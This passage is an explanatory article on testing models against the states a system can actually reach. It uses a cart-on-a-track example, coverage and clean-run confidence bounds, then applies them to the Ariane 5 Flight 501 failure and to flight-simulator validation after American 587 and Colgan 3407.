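# Testing simulators, controllers and learned models on the states a system can reach

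## Reachable states, test samples and four kinds of error

Engineers usually test a simulator, a controller or a learned model by running it from a chosen starting condition and comparing its behavior with a requirement or with measurements from the real machine. The alternative is formal verification, which proves mathematically that the system never breaks the requirement. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) reviewed test methods for cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They found that formal verification often has trouble with large problems, and that testing a sample of runs is often the only feasible method.

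Dang and Nahhal point out in *Randomized Simulation of Hybrid Systems For Circuit Validation* that a sample of runs can reveal an error but cannot prove the system correct unless it is exhaustive. How much a partial sample shows depends on how well its runs cover the situations the system will meet in service. Testers often generate runs from random inputs, but a working controller drives the system toward a goal, and on the way the system may pass through conditions that random inputs almost never produce.

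### A cart on a numbered track

In a toy example, a cart starts in cell 0 of a track with 1,000 cells, numbered 0 to 999. At each step it moves one cell left or right, except in cell 0, where a buffer blocks the move left and it always moves right. A run lasts 79 steps.

The cart's state is everything about it at a given moment that affects its next step, apart from the next input. Here the state is just the cart's cell number, but a real cart's state would include its speed. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, so a controller is a policy. The cart runs in closed loop, meaning that each action changes the state from which the policy picks the next one. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one whole run. We are testing a model of the cart, a program that takes a cell and a move and returns the next cell. The model passes an acceptance test if it reproduces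 every sampled transition within a tolerance.

The reachable set is the set of states the system can get to. Dang and Nahhal define it, for a start state x₀, as all states y = φ(t, x₀, u) for some time t ≥ 0 and some admissible input u, where φ(t, x₀, u) is the state the system reaches at time t from x₀ under u. With a limit of 79 steps, the cart can reach cells 0 to 79, which are 80 of the 1,000 cells.

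The reachable set depends on the starting state, the length of the run, any disturbances and the policy. A cart that starts in cell 500 can reach cells 421 to 579. From the original starting cell, a 10-step run gets no further than cell 10. A disturbance such as a tail wind that can push the cart one extra cell at every step raises the limit from cell 79 to cell 158. Under a policy that turns the cart round at cell 30, the cart cannot go beyond that cell, however long the run.

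Suppose the tester runs the cart with a coin-flip policy, which tosses a fair coin for each move, and the customer will run it with a forward policy, which always moves right. Both policies can reach cell 79, but the coin-flip policy needs 78 lucky tosses in a row to get there, a chance of about 1 in 3 × 10²³. Occupancy captures this difference, which a list of reachable cells leaves out. It is a probability distribution that gives the share of time a policy spends taking each action in each state. The coin-flip cart spends well over four-fifths of its time in cells 0 to 9, while the forward cart spends exactly one-eightieth of its time in each of the 80 cells and never moves left.

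*An Enclosed Mode Is a Gauge Choice* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) defines the reachable query set relative to a particular test policy and a distribution of starting states. The set contains the state-action pairs that trajectories of limited length visit with positive probability. In continuous spaces, where any single point has probability zero, the paper uses the support of the occupancy instead. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much two policies can differ in a small chess-like game with a cap on its length. Random play reached the cap in 3% of games, and competent play reached it in 43%. Both papers belong to a set of three related preprints by the same author, all unreviewed and all on small test systems.

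### Coverage, and when to stop

Testers can decide whether testing is complete by measuring state-space coverage, the share of a stated set of states that the tests have visited. If that set includes all 1,000 cells but the cart can reach only 80 of them, coverage can never exceed 8%, and a rule that ends testing at 90% coverage will never be satisfied.

Finer measures of coverage have the same limit. Dang and Nahhal use the star discrepancy, which measures how unevenly points fill a space. For every box that starts at the lower corner of the state space, it compares the box's share of the test points with its share of the volume. The largest difference is D*, and coverage is 1 − D*. On the track, the box made of cells 0 to 79 holds all of the test points and 8% of the length, a difference of 0.92, so coverage again stops at 8%.

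Testers can correct the coverage figure by leaving unreachable states out of the total. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) describes how testers of embedded software can mark a goal as infeasible, and stop counting it, once they have a proof that no test can cover it. If they exclude cells 80 to 999 this way, visiting each of the other 80 gives 100% coverage. In very small systems, testers can list every reachable state. Aguilar Martín checked a model of tic-tac-toe, written by a language model, on all 5,478 reachable states, and the absence of any relevant mismatch amounted to a proof. This is rarely possible in larger systems. According to *Methodology for Biasing Random Simulation for Rapid Coverage of Corner Cases* (2021), engineers designing analogue circuits typically do not know the exact boundary of the reachable set, and a coverage target they set by judgement may include states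 that the circuit cannot enter.

If the ceiling is unknown, a tester can still watch how fast coverage rises toward it. Corso and colleagues report a growth measure

g(V) = ΔC(V) / Δ|V|,

where V is the set of sampled points, |V| their number and C(V) their coverage. When g falls below a threshold, testing may end, since more samples seem unlikely to add anything. The attraction is that g needs no knowledge of the reachable set.

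On the track, however, the rule gives the wrong answer. Forty coin-flip runs typically get as far as cell 23, and a thousand get to about cell 31. The extra 960 runs add only eight cells, or one for every 120 runs. Almost any sensible threshold would end the campaign there, with 32 of the 80 reachable cells visited. The forward policy crosses the other 48 on every run. Slow growth can mean that the tests have covered the reachable set or that the test policy is bad at getting further, and g has the same value in both cases.

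Esposito, Kim and Kumar, who invented the measure, used it to guide the search. In *Adaptive RRTs for Validating Hybrid Robotic Control Systems*, they search with trees of simulated trajectories that branch out from a starting state, and their method starts new trees when a tree's growth slows too much. Treating slow growth as a reason to change the search seems the sounder interpretation. Sheikhi and Bak (2023) also guide the search in *Coverage Explorer*. Their program picks target states in thinly covered regions and computes inputs that should bring the system near them, because they find that randomly generated runs cover particular segments of the state space and leave large areas unexplored. Near-duplicates add little to their coverage score. For example, on a line from 0 to 100, two visited states at 20 and 60 score about 2, and adding a third at 25 raises the score only to about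 2.6.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on driving simulation, proposes a more demanding stopping rule. Testing stops only when coverage growth is small, the latest runs have turned up few or no new kinds of valid failure, and the uncertainty interval around the estimated failure probability is narrow. A coin-flip campaign on the track could meet all these conditions and still miss cells 32 to 79. The framework guards against this by requiring that the runs come from the driving planner under test and that the evidence count for that planner only.

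### What a run of clean tests shows

Coverage counts states. A tester can instead ask about probability: given that N trajectories showed no error, how common could the error be?

Suppose that one test trajectory triggers a certain event with probability r. It misses the event with probability 1 − r. If the trajectories are independent, the chances multiply, and all N miss with probability

(1 − r)^N,

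which for small r is close to e^(−rN). Aguilar Martín gives this proof for sampled games, but the argument is the elementary one for repeated coin tosses and holds for any event at all.

Suppose the model of the cart is wrong at cell 22, whichever way the cart moves from there. A coin-flip run reaches cell 22 about once in 40 tries, so r is about 0.025. Forty runs will hit the error once on average, but the chance that all 40 miss it is 0.975⁴⁰, or about 0.363. More than a third of testers who do 40 runs will see nothing wrong and accept the model. Getting that chance below 5% takes 119 runs.

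In practice r is unknown, and the tester reasons backwards from the clean result. If r were larger than some value ρ, then N clean runs would have a probability of at most (1 − ρ)^N, and this is never more than e^(−ρN). Set e^(−ρN) equal to a small δ and solve for ρ. The result is that, with confidence 1 − δ,

r ≤ ln(1/δ) / N.

For 300 clean runs at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, ln 20 is about 3.0, and the bound is 3.0/300, or 1%. The 95% confidence is a property of the procedure, in that if r were above 1%, fewer than 5% of 300-run series would be entirely clean. Corso and colleagues give a looser bound, based on Hoeffding's general inequality for averages. With the same 300 runs it gives r ≤ 7.8%, and reaching 1% takes more than 18,000 clean runs. The direct argument gives a tighter bound because it uses the fact that every run was clean, while Hoeffding's inequality covers any mixture of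 outcomes.

The event can be "the model disagrees with the real cart somewhere in this run by more than the tolerance". Three hundred clean runs then show, at 95% confidence, that at most 1% of such runs would expose a disagreement. This holds for a state space of any size, with no list of reachable states and no assumption about the shape of the error. (Bounds that assume smoothness can say more about the places between samples; they come up with robot simulators.)

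The formula (1 − r)^N assumes that the runs are independent, and this assumption fails easily. N counts trajectories, not steps. The 300 runs of the cart contain 23,700 transitions, but each transition depends on the one before, so N is 300. Running the same 40 trajectories again after each correction to the model doesn't increase N either. For runs that depend on one another, Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, replaces (1 − r)^N with the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N), where rᵢ is the chance that run i triggers the event given that no earlier run did. This product is exact, but it can't be calculated from the overall rate r alone.

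The model must also be finished before the test runs begin. If a developer adjusts a program until it fits a sample, its agreement with that sample is weaker evidence that it will fit other runs. Aguilar Martín measured this effect in programs written by language models. Of 214 programs that agreed with the trajectories used to build them, 121 failed on a new batch.

The other assumption is about the distribution behind r, which is the rate under the test policy, starting states and disturbances. If use follows the same distribution, the 1% bound still applies. If use makes every event at most c times as likely as testing does, the bound becomes c times 1%, which is still useful when c is 2 or 5. For the cart, c is at least 2⁷⁸, because the forward run is certain in use and has a probability of 1 in 2⁷⁸ in coin-flip testing. The bound on errors in use is then far above 100%, so it rules nothing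 out.

Importance sampling can correct for moderate mismatches between testing and use. As Corso and colleagues describe it, the method draws test runs from a distribution under which failures are more common, then weights each result by the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in testing. But every failure that can happen in use needs some chance of turning up in the tests, and the estimate becomes unreliable when a few runs carry enormous weights. Coin-flip testing of the forward cart has the second problem, because the one run that matters would carry a weight of 2⁷⁸ and in practice will never come up.

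### Four errors on one track

An error is a place where the model and the real cart disagree. We give the model one error at a time, making it predict a jump of two cells where the real cart moves one. We test the model on coin-flip runs and then use it with the forward policy. Every run starts at cell 0 and lasts 79 steps.

| Where the model is wrong | Coin-flip tests reach it | Forward policy reaches it | Consequence |
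|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 5, moving right | In most runs | In every run | Tests find an error that matters |
| Cell 5, moving left | In most runs | Never | Tests find an error that does not affect this use |
| Cell 50, either move | About once in 100 million runs | In every run | Tests miss an error that matters |
| Cell 500, either move | Never | Never | Tests miss an error that does not affect this use |

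People design tests to catch errors like the one at cell 5 when the cart moves right. It shows up at once and someone repairs it. The leftward error at the same cell also shows up, and it may lead a tester to reject a model that would have served its purpose. Whether to repair it depends on the cost and on how long the customer will keep driving only forward.

No policy that starts at cell 0 and has 79 steps can reach cell 500, so no test run from cell 0 can expose the error there, and no run in use can be harmed by it. Aguilar Martín proves a general version of this for acceptance tests. The error is harmless only under these conditions. If the run starts at cell 450, cell 500 is just 50 steps away. In his experiments, the same wrong model was undetectable and harmless in some setups and detectable and harmful in others, depending on where he cut an opening in a barrier and on which side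 of the barrier the runs started.

When a planner uses the model under test, the states reached should include those the planner only imagines. The planner tries out action sequences inside the model and executes the best, so it consults the model about many states that the real system never enters. An error in one of those states can change the choice of action. Aguilar Martín therefore bounds the harm in terms of the planner's queries. If returns are scaled from 0 to 1, the loss from planning on the wrong model is at most the probability that, at least once in an episode, the planner consults the model at a point where it is wrong. The actual loss can be much smaller, because some errors that the planner encounters on every run have little effect on the return.

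The remaining case is an error at cell 50. The model passes the acceptance test, but the forward cart meets the error on every trip. More testing of the same kind would barely help, since a million coin-flip runs would still have a 99% chance of missing the error. The clean result also gives the tester no warning, because a model that is right everywhere would produce the same record. In the terms of the circuit-testing paper, simulation misses exactly the bad states that are reachable but outside the covered set.

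Such an error may also steer the system that relies on the model toward the state where the model is wrong. A planner picks the action sequence that scores best in the model, so if the model wrongly predicts a large reward at cell 50, the planner will head for cell 50. Random testing does not favor that cell. In one of Aguilar Martín's control problems, a region lay behind a barrier with a concealed gap. The random test policy entered the region in none of 100 runs, while a simple scripted controller given the gap's location entered it in all 100.

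On the track, the remedy takes only one run of the forward policy, which exposes the error at cell 50. It is harder to apply outside toy examples. The deployed policy may not exist when testing begins, or real runs of it may be dangerous. And when a planner uses the model to choose its actions, correcting the model changes the planner's behaviour and the states it reaches, so the tester has to sample again.

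## Ariane 5 Flight 501: software checked against another rocket's trajectory

Moving a component from one machine to another may change the states it can reach, even if nobody alters the component. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency CNES lost a rocket this way on June 4, 1996. The first Ariane 5 carried guidance software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. Jézéquel and Meyer put the loss at $500 million in *Design by Contract* (1997).

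The agencies set up an independent inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions. The board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to one number that grew too large for the format the software converted it to. Simulations run after the flight with the rocket's actual trajectory reproduced the failure.

### From an oversized number to a lost rocket

The number arose in the inertial reference system, a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. The unit works out the rocket's orientation and motion and sends them to the main on-board computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 had two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running on standby.

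Before launch, each unit runs an alignment function, which uses gravity and the Earth's rotation to find the vertical and north. The calculation assumes the rocket is standing still at a known position. On Ariane 5, the function had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight and processed the rocket's movements as sensor errors.

The alignment software computed a value called horizontal bias, which indicated how precise the alignment was. The value depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed, and Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The software stored the horizontal bias as a 64-bit floating-point number and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. During the flight the value exceeded 32,767, and the conversion raised an error that the code there did not handle.

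The specification required the unit to respond to every such error by reporting a failure, saving the details to memory and shutting down the processor. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, leaving the main computer with no working unit to switch to. The active unit was sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore the boosters from the main stage, which set off the self-destruct system.

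| Seconds from main-engine ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The units enter flight mode, with alignment still running |
| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | The standby unit shuts down |
| About 36.75 | The active unit shuts down |
| About 39 | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 | Scheduled end of the alignment function |

The second unit gave no protection because it ran the same program on nearly the same inputs. If two units fail independently, each with probability p, they both fail with probability p², but a shared software error keeps that probability close to p. Lions and his colleagues blamed the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which shutting down the unit and switching to the backup is a sensible response.

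### Why the conversion had no protection

The developers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, to keep the computer's workload below 80% of its capacity. They reasoned that each of the three was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

That argument amounts to the claim that the horizontal bias fits in 16 bits in every state the unit can reach while the alignment function is running. The claim was true for Ariane 4. The board found that the value could not reach the limit during the first 40 seconds of an Ariane 4 flight, and that there was an adequate margin. On that rocket, the missing protection was like the error at cell 500 of the track, which no run from cell 0 can reach. Ariane 5 accelerated differently and flew a different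 path, so a normal flight would take the value above the limit and trigger the flaw in the same code.

Jézéquel and Meyer say that the analysis was right for Ariane 4 but did not hold for Ariane 5. The Lions inquiry board, however, found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and it concluded that nobody had fully understood what values the horizontal bias could take after lift-off. The developers' conclusion was therefore correct for Ariane 4, but it seems to have rested on much less than a proof. The source code also didn't refer to the justification, which was buried in the project's documentation, so an engineer on Ariane 5 would have had trouble finding the argument, let alone repeating it with the new rocket's figures.

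The reachable set also depended on how long the function ran. On earlier Ariane rockets, engineers kept alignment running past lift-off so that if a countdown stopped in its last few seconds, they could restart it without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, during which the launch window might close. This feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need it, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software. If the function had stopped at lift-off, the horizontal velocity in flight could not have caused the overflow.

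Ariane 4's flight record could not have justified the reuse. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) counts 113 successful Ariane 4 launches and three failures between 1988 and 2003. Even if all 113 successes had come before June 1996 and had used the same type of unit, the earlier formula for clean runs would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that at most 2.7% of Ariane 4 flights would trigger the overflow. The true figure was zero, yet a normal Ariane 5 flight triggered it, so the bound did not apply to the new rocket, and more Ariane 4 flights would not have changed that.

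### What the tests covered

The project tested Ariane 5's flight control system at four levels: individual equipment, the main computer's software, the assembled rocket stages and finally the whole system. Each level was meant to check what the previous one could not.

At the equipment stage, testers subjected the inertial unit to harsher environmental conditions than they expected on Ariane 5, but they never ran it through the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's requirements, which the supplier tested against. Sommerville (2000), in *Ariane 5 launcher failure*, adds that Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function in flight, so no requirement or test covered it there.

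Ignoring large values of the horizontal bias resembles excluding unreachable states from a coverage target, but without the required proof that they are unreachable. The justification came from Ariane 4, and nobody verified it for Ariane 5.

The whole-system tests did use Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers ran many closed-loop simulations of complete flights, including some with altered atmospheric conditions, altered rocket parameters and failed equipment. They connected much of the real equipment but replaced the inertial units with two software models. They used the real units only in some open-loop tests of the units' electrical connections and basic communication with the main computer.

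Unlike the real unit, the software models did not overflow in the states that Ariane 5 was about to reach. Nobody could have noticed this difference in testing, because nobody ran the real unit on Ariane 5's trajectory.

The project originally planned to connect the real units and feed them simulated sensor signals, but dropped this plan in 1992 for four reasons. Engineers considered the units fully qualified by the equipment tests. The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check navigation. Engineers could not make real units fail on demand, as they could with a model. Finally, the units worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation facility in steps of 6 milliseconds, which complicated the connection.

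Lions and his colleagues accepted that these points were technically valid but thought the decision carried a definite risk, since the purpose of a system test is to check the whole system for its particular use. They would have given up some accuracy to include the real units in the test. The timing of the failure supports their view, because the horizontal bias crossed its limit about ten seconds before the alignment function was due to stop. A slightly inaccurate signal would probably have caused the same overflow a little earlier or later.

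The board wrote that a simpler test of the unit by itself, done by the supplier or at acceptance, would have exposed the failure. A tester would place the unit on a turntable to reproduce the rocket's rotation and inject artificial accelerometer signals that matched the predicted Ariane 5 flight. The board was less confident about the system simulations, writing that they could have detected the failure if they had included the unit.

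### Testing beyond the expected states

Both tests depend on someone knowing that the Ariane 5 trajectory matters. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Garlington (1997) infers from the trajectory's omission that the partners wrongly assumed the two rockets had very similar flight profiles. If experts can be wrong about which states a system will reach, that is a reason to test code on states nobody expects.

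This would have been straightforward for the inertial unit, because a tester on the ground can inject signals for any speed, including speeds that no planned rocket reaches. Raising the simulated horizontal velocity until something failed would have revealed the limit without any knowledge of Ariane 5. The project already accepted this reasoning for hardware, as the harsher environmental tests show. The board thought engineers should be similarly cautious about software and assume it is faulty until the best available methods demonstrate that it is correct. The project had instead assumed that software was correct until it was shown to be faulty.

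Jézéquel and Meyer defend the developers on this point. They argue that someone who has proved that a condition cannot occur is entitled not to check for it, and that a program that checked for every possible and impossible event would get no useful work done. Testing has no natural end either, since there are always more inputs to try. Garlington, who had written flight-control software for military aircraft since 1984, adds that extra code can introduce new errors. In his draft of July 1997, he also says that extra checks take time from other safety work, and that if engineers switch the checks on for testing and off for flight, the program they fly has different timing from the one they tested.

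Extra protection also helps only if the software can respond usefully when it detects a problem. The horizontal bias was an easy case because nothing needed the value in flight, so the software could have discarded it. Choosing a response is generally hard for a system that can neither stop nor ask a human operator. Garlington thought that continuing to send estimates, as the board suggested, could hide the random hardware faults that the shutdown was meant to catch.

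These objections are stronger against protection than against testing. Checks that run during flight use processor time, so the 80% workload target was a reason to leave some out and can explain why the conversion had no protection. It can't explain why nobody tested the conversion at higher velocities, because tests on the ground use none of the flight computer's spare capacity. The remaining objections to testing are that it takes time and that someone has to decide how far beyond the expected range to go.

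One way to reduce that burden is to find the limit once and write it down. Jézéquel and Meyer recommend writing it as a precondition, a condition attached to a routine that must be true before the routine runs. In their example, the horizontal bias must not exceed a stated maximum. They think reviewers who checked such conditions would probably have discovered the mismatch with Ariane 5.

Garlington doubts that the proposed precondition would have caught the fault. The supplier's reviewers did not have the Ariane 5 flight profile, and the condition would have held for Ariane 4 data. The precondition also lacked a lower limit, so it would have missed an overflow from a large negative value. He had more faith in an integrated test with the real unit. The fault arose in normal operation on a normal flight path with no earlier failure, so an ordinary test flight would very likely have triggered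 it, and nobody would have overlooked a complete shutdown.

For this flight, Garlington has the better argument. A written limit prevents an accident only if someone compares it with the new trajectory, and the project had agreed not to supply the trajectory. Still, a written limit makes that comparison easy whenever engineers reuse the software. In *The Ariane Flight Failure*, Le Lann thinks it is inappropriate to blame the software engineers and attributes the loss to a failure of system engineering. He writes that a good software method might, with luck, have led someone to ask what values the horizontal velocity could take, but he regards the software errors as consequences of earlier faults in the design of the whole system.

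### What the board recommended

Lions and his colleagues made 14 recommendations, several of which addressed the gap between the states that had been tested and those the rocket could reach. The board asked for trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and for complete closed-loop simulations before every mission, with as much real equipment as technically feasible. It wanted engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and to verify the range of every internal variable. It also wanted suppliers to state all restrictions on the use of their equipment. The board thought such a statement for the inertial unit would have revealed the unit's conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory.

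The inquiry board also recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running only the software needed in flight. This leaves testers fewer states to cover. The board also recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best estimates. This can limit the damage from errors that every test missed, even if nobody foresaw them.

In *Ariane 501* (1996), a press release that accompanied the report, ESA promised to act on all the recommendations. It would run real trajectories on the electronics of the inertial units and end the automatic processor shutdown. It also planned for later stages of testing to repeat some of what earlier stages had covered.

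## Flight simulators and the limits of their flight-test data

Pilots use simulators to practise manoeuvres that would be too dangerous in a real airliner. The same danger limits what engineers can measure in flight tests, so a pilot can fly a simulator into conditions where nobody has recorded how the real aircraft behaves. The displays and motion platform keep working in those conditions, and the pilot cannot tell that the simulator is no longer based on flight-test data.

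The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the standards for flight simulators. It tightened them in *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards for Extended Envelope and Adverse Weather* (2016), which lists airline accidents that poor simulators may have contributed to, including American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001 and Colgan Air Flight 3407 in 2009.

### How engineers build and qualify a simulator

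The core of a flight simulator is an aerodynamic model, a set of tables from which the program works out the forces on the aircraft. Lift, for example, is

L = ½ρV²S·C_L,

where ρ is the density of the air, V the airspeed, S the wing area and C_L a coefficient from the tables. C_L depends mainly on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. Other coefficients also depend on sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side. Many times a second, the program looks up the coefficients, computes the forces and calculates the aircraft's next state.

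Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a limit. Past that limit the airflow separates from the wing, lift drops and the aircraft stalls. It may shake, drop its nose or roll to one side.

Engineers fit the tables to flight-test data, which usually come from the aircraft's manufacturer. A simulator maker can also put instruments on an aircraft and fly its own tests. The FAA then evaluates the finished simulator in two ways, according to *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). In an objective test, the simulator repeats a manoeuvre flown in the real aircraft, and its response must match the recording within published tolerances. In a subjective evaluation, assessors compare the simulator with the aircraft over a much wider range of normal operations. Some tolerances apply to the equipment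 rather than the aerodynamics. Under the 2016 standards, for instance, the instruments and motion platform may lag by up to 100 milliseconds and the visual display by up to 120.

An objective test is an acceptance test, like the one for the cart model, and covers only the recorded manoeuvres. US standards have required stall tests since 1980, but the FAA found that these mostly checked the speed at which the simulator stalled. A simulator could stall at the right speed and then handle quite differently from the aircraft.

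### The validation envelope

The validation envelope is the range of angle of attack and sideslip in which data support the model. Engineers divide the model's range into regions according to the evidence behind it:

- **Flight-tested:** engineers have compared the model with recordings from the real aircraft.
- **Wind-tunnel:** the tables come from measurements on a scale model, or from calculation, and nobody has checked them in flight.
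- **Extrapolated:** engineers have no measurements, so they extend the curves past the last data point or hold the last value constant.

Suppose an aircraft stalls at an angle of attack of 14 degrees, but its flight-test data stop at 12. If engineers extend the lift curve as a straight line, the simulated wing will produce more lift at 16 degrees than at 14. The student will keep flying at an angle where the real aircraft would stall, and no objective test below 12 degrees will reveal the error.

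The envelope has only two dimensions, angle of attack and sideslip, while the aircraft's state also includes its speed, rates of rotation and control positions. Two manoeuvres can pass through the same point in the envelope at very different roll rates. An exercise that stays inside the envelope can still train pilots incorrectly if the simulator misrepresents the controls or the cause of the upset.

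### Flight 587: an exercise that switched off the controls

American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600 with 260 people aboard, crashed in Queens, New York, on November 12, 2001, shortly after takeoff. The plane had flown through the turbulent wake of the airliner ahead, and the first officer had pushed the rudder pedals hard in alternate directions. The vertical stabilizer, or tail fin, which holds the movable rudder, broke off.

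The first officer had trained in the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, including four rounds of simulator training between 1997 and 2000. One exercise taught recovery from an extreme bank. The instructor told the pilots they were taking off behind a heavy jet, then pressed a button that rolled the simulated aircraft about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other.

To make sure the aircraft rolled that far, the program ignored the pilot's roll and rudder controls until the bank reached 50 degrees or 10 seconds had passed. Once the bank passed 50 degrees, it restored them over 1.3 seconds. Pilots did not know about this, and instructors commonly told them to react quickly.

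| | The exercise | Real aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Bank caused by a wake | Past 90 degrees | In the few reports from pilots of large airliners, usually 30 degrees or less and never over 60 |
| Response to the first control inputs | None | Immediate roll from the control wheel; yaw and then more roll from the rudder |
| Full pedal travel at 240 knots | 10.3 to 18.9 degrees | 7.9 degrees on the A300-600 |

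The pedal travel differed because the software modeled rudder cables that stretched more than the real ones. The loss of control response probably mattered more. In 2002, six pilots repeated the exercise for the NTSB using four methods, from partial wheel with no rudder to full wheel with full rudder. The average maximum bank varied only from 104 to 107 degrees across the methods, so a pilot could press the pedal to its stop and see almost no difference in the result.

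American's manager of simulation engineering said that the exercises stayed within valid simulator data and that the developers had left the manufacturers' tables unchanged. The FAA could not confirm that the simulator matched the aircraft in such manoeuvres, because the manufacturers had provided no flight-test data for them. Even if the manager was right and the rudder tables were accurate, pilots could not learn how the rudder works while the pedals had no effect in the simulation.

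Several people had warned the airline in 1997. Its managing director of flight operations technical wrote that the simulators did not accurately reproduce the aircraft at high angles of attack and were very likely to give pilots false confidence. Airbus's chief test pilot discussed simulators with the airline and told colleagues that the simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles". When the manufacturers later criticized its rudder teaching, the airline replied that it did not advocate "rudder first" or "rudder only". Its training video did tell pilots to apply the rudder smoothly and in small amounts.

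On the day of the accident, the wake would have rolled Flight 587 only about 10 degrees further into a 23-degree left bank. The first officer turned the wheel rapidly to the right and pressed the right pedal. The aircraft rolled and yawed sharply to the right, and he made five more full pedal inputs in alternating directions. After 6.5 seconds the fin broke off, under about twice the highest load its designers expected in service. If he had stopped at any point before then, the aircraft's natural stability would have brought the sideslip back to nearly zero.

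The NTSB thought the pilot probably blamed the wake for motions he was causing himself. In the exercise, the simulated aircraft rolled slightly one way and then violently the other, and control inputs had no effect at first. A pilot who expected the same in flight could easily blame the wake for the aircraft's sudden roll to the right. The Board concluded that the exercise could have given him an exaggerated view of wakes and led him to develop control habits that would produce a very different response in flight than in the simulator.

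"Could have" seems the right strength for that conclusion. A captain who flew with the first officer in 1997 remembered him making rapid, full, alternating rudder inputs after a minor wake encounter. The first officer insisted that the airline's program had taught him to use the rudder that way. He had attended the program's classroom course in March 1997 but did not start its simulator training until November, so he may have had the habit before he flew the exercise.

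The NTSB (2004) announced on October 26, 2004, that the cause was the loss of the fin under loads created by the first officer's unnecessary and excessive pedal inputs. It listed the design of the Airbus rudder system and elements of the airline's training program as contributing factors. The Board therefore treated the simulator exercise as part of a contributing factor, not the cause.

American later stopped presenting the exercise as a wake encounter. The instructor now puts the simulator into an upset, freezes it to discuss the situation and then hands control to the pilot.

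### Flight 3407 and the extended models

When the industry wrote a common guide to upset training in the late 1990s, the aircraft manufacturers wanted simulator exercises to stay within normal flight and stop at the stall warning. This limit would have kept the exercises close to the flight-test data but left students without practice in a full stall.

On February 12, 2009, the pilot of Colgan Air Flight 3407, a DHC-8-400 approaching to land, responded incorrectly to a stall warning. He then repeatedly resisted the stick pusher, a device that moves the control column forward to lower the nose. In August 2010, Public Law 111-216 made stall and upset training mandatory for airline crews. In 2013 the FAA required airlines to give this training in simulators, so the simulators' models had to cover the stall.

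The 2016 standards, in Part 60 of the federal aviation regulations, require a simulator used for full-stall training to model the aircraft at angles of attack up to at least 10 degrees beyond the stall. The simulator maker CAE objected that a pilot who recovers correctly lowers the angle of attack at once and never reaches those angles. The FAA kept the figure because trainees make mistakes, and it did not want the model to end abruptly when one of them overshot.

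Whether a 10-degree extension is enough to cover an accident like Flight 3407 depends on where it is measured from. The wing stalled at an angle of attack of about 14 degrees, the stick pusher activated at about 17.5, and the angle peaked at about 27. The NTSB measured from the aerodynamic stall and put the peak 13 degrees beyond it, outside the extension. The FAA measured from the pusher's activation, which puts the peak roughly at the edge of the required range. The FAA's final definition of a stall includes activation of the pusher, along with signs such as strong shaking and a nose drop that the pilot cannot readily stop.

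The FAA's better argument was that an instructor should normally stop a training exercise soon after the trainee first resists the pusher, whereas the aircraft reached its peak only after the pilot had made repeated wrong inputs over 30 seconds. Like a shorter run of the cart, stopping early reduces the set of states that the model must cover. This doesn't help with a real stall, because the crew has no instructor to end it.

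The FAA also relied on an unpublished simulator study, which found that 10 degrees should cover most overshoots. The accident records are stronger evidence because they don't depend on how accurately a simulator models stalls. On Pinnacle Airlines Flight 3701 in 2004, the pusher first activated at about 10.5 degrees. The angle of attack did not leave the range that the new standard would cover until about 11 seconds later, just before the fourth activation.

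Aircraft makers also asked why the requirement should apply to airliners whose computers prevent a stall. While that protection works, the aircraft cannot reach a stall. The FAA pointed to Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501 in 2014, which both lost the protection and crashed. Crews may therefore need to recognize a stall when the system that normally prevents it has failed.

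The new standards also let instructors see when a simulator leaves its validated range. For upset training, the instructor's station must provide information on the simulator's expected fidelity, the aircraft's operating limits and the student's control inputs. The FAA added the current angle of attack and the angle at which the aircraft stalls to this list. It dropped a proposed requirement for audio and video recording and allowed methods other than a graphical display for presenting the information.

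Such a display could have shown an instructor on the American Airlines exercise that students were using too much rudder. But if the manoeuvre did stay within the range of valid data, the fidelity indicator would have given no warning. An instructor would still have needed to know that the program was ignoring the controls and that the wake was unrealistically strong.

The standards took effect on May 31, 2016. After March 12, 2019, airlines could use existing simulators for the specified manoeuvres only if those simulators had qualified under the new requirements. Simulators not used for full-stall training do not need the stall qualification. Part 60, *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use*, now also refers to additional requirements for powered-lift aircraft, which can take off vertically and then fly on wings.

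### Test pilots' judgement in place of measurements

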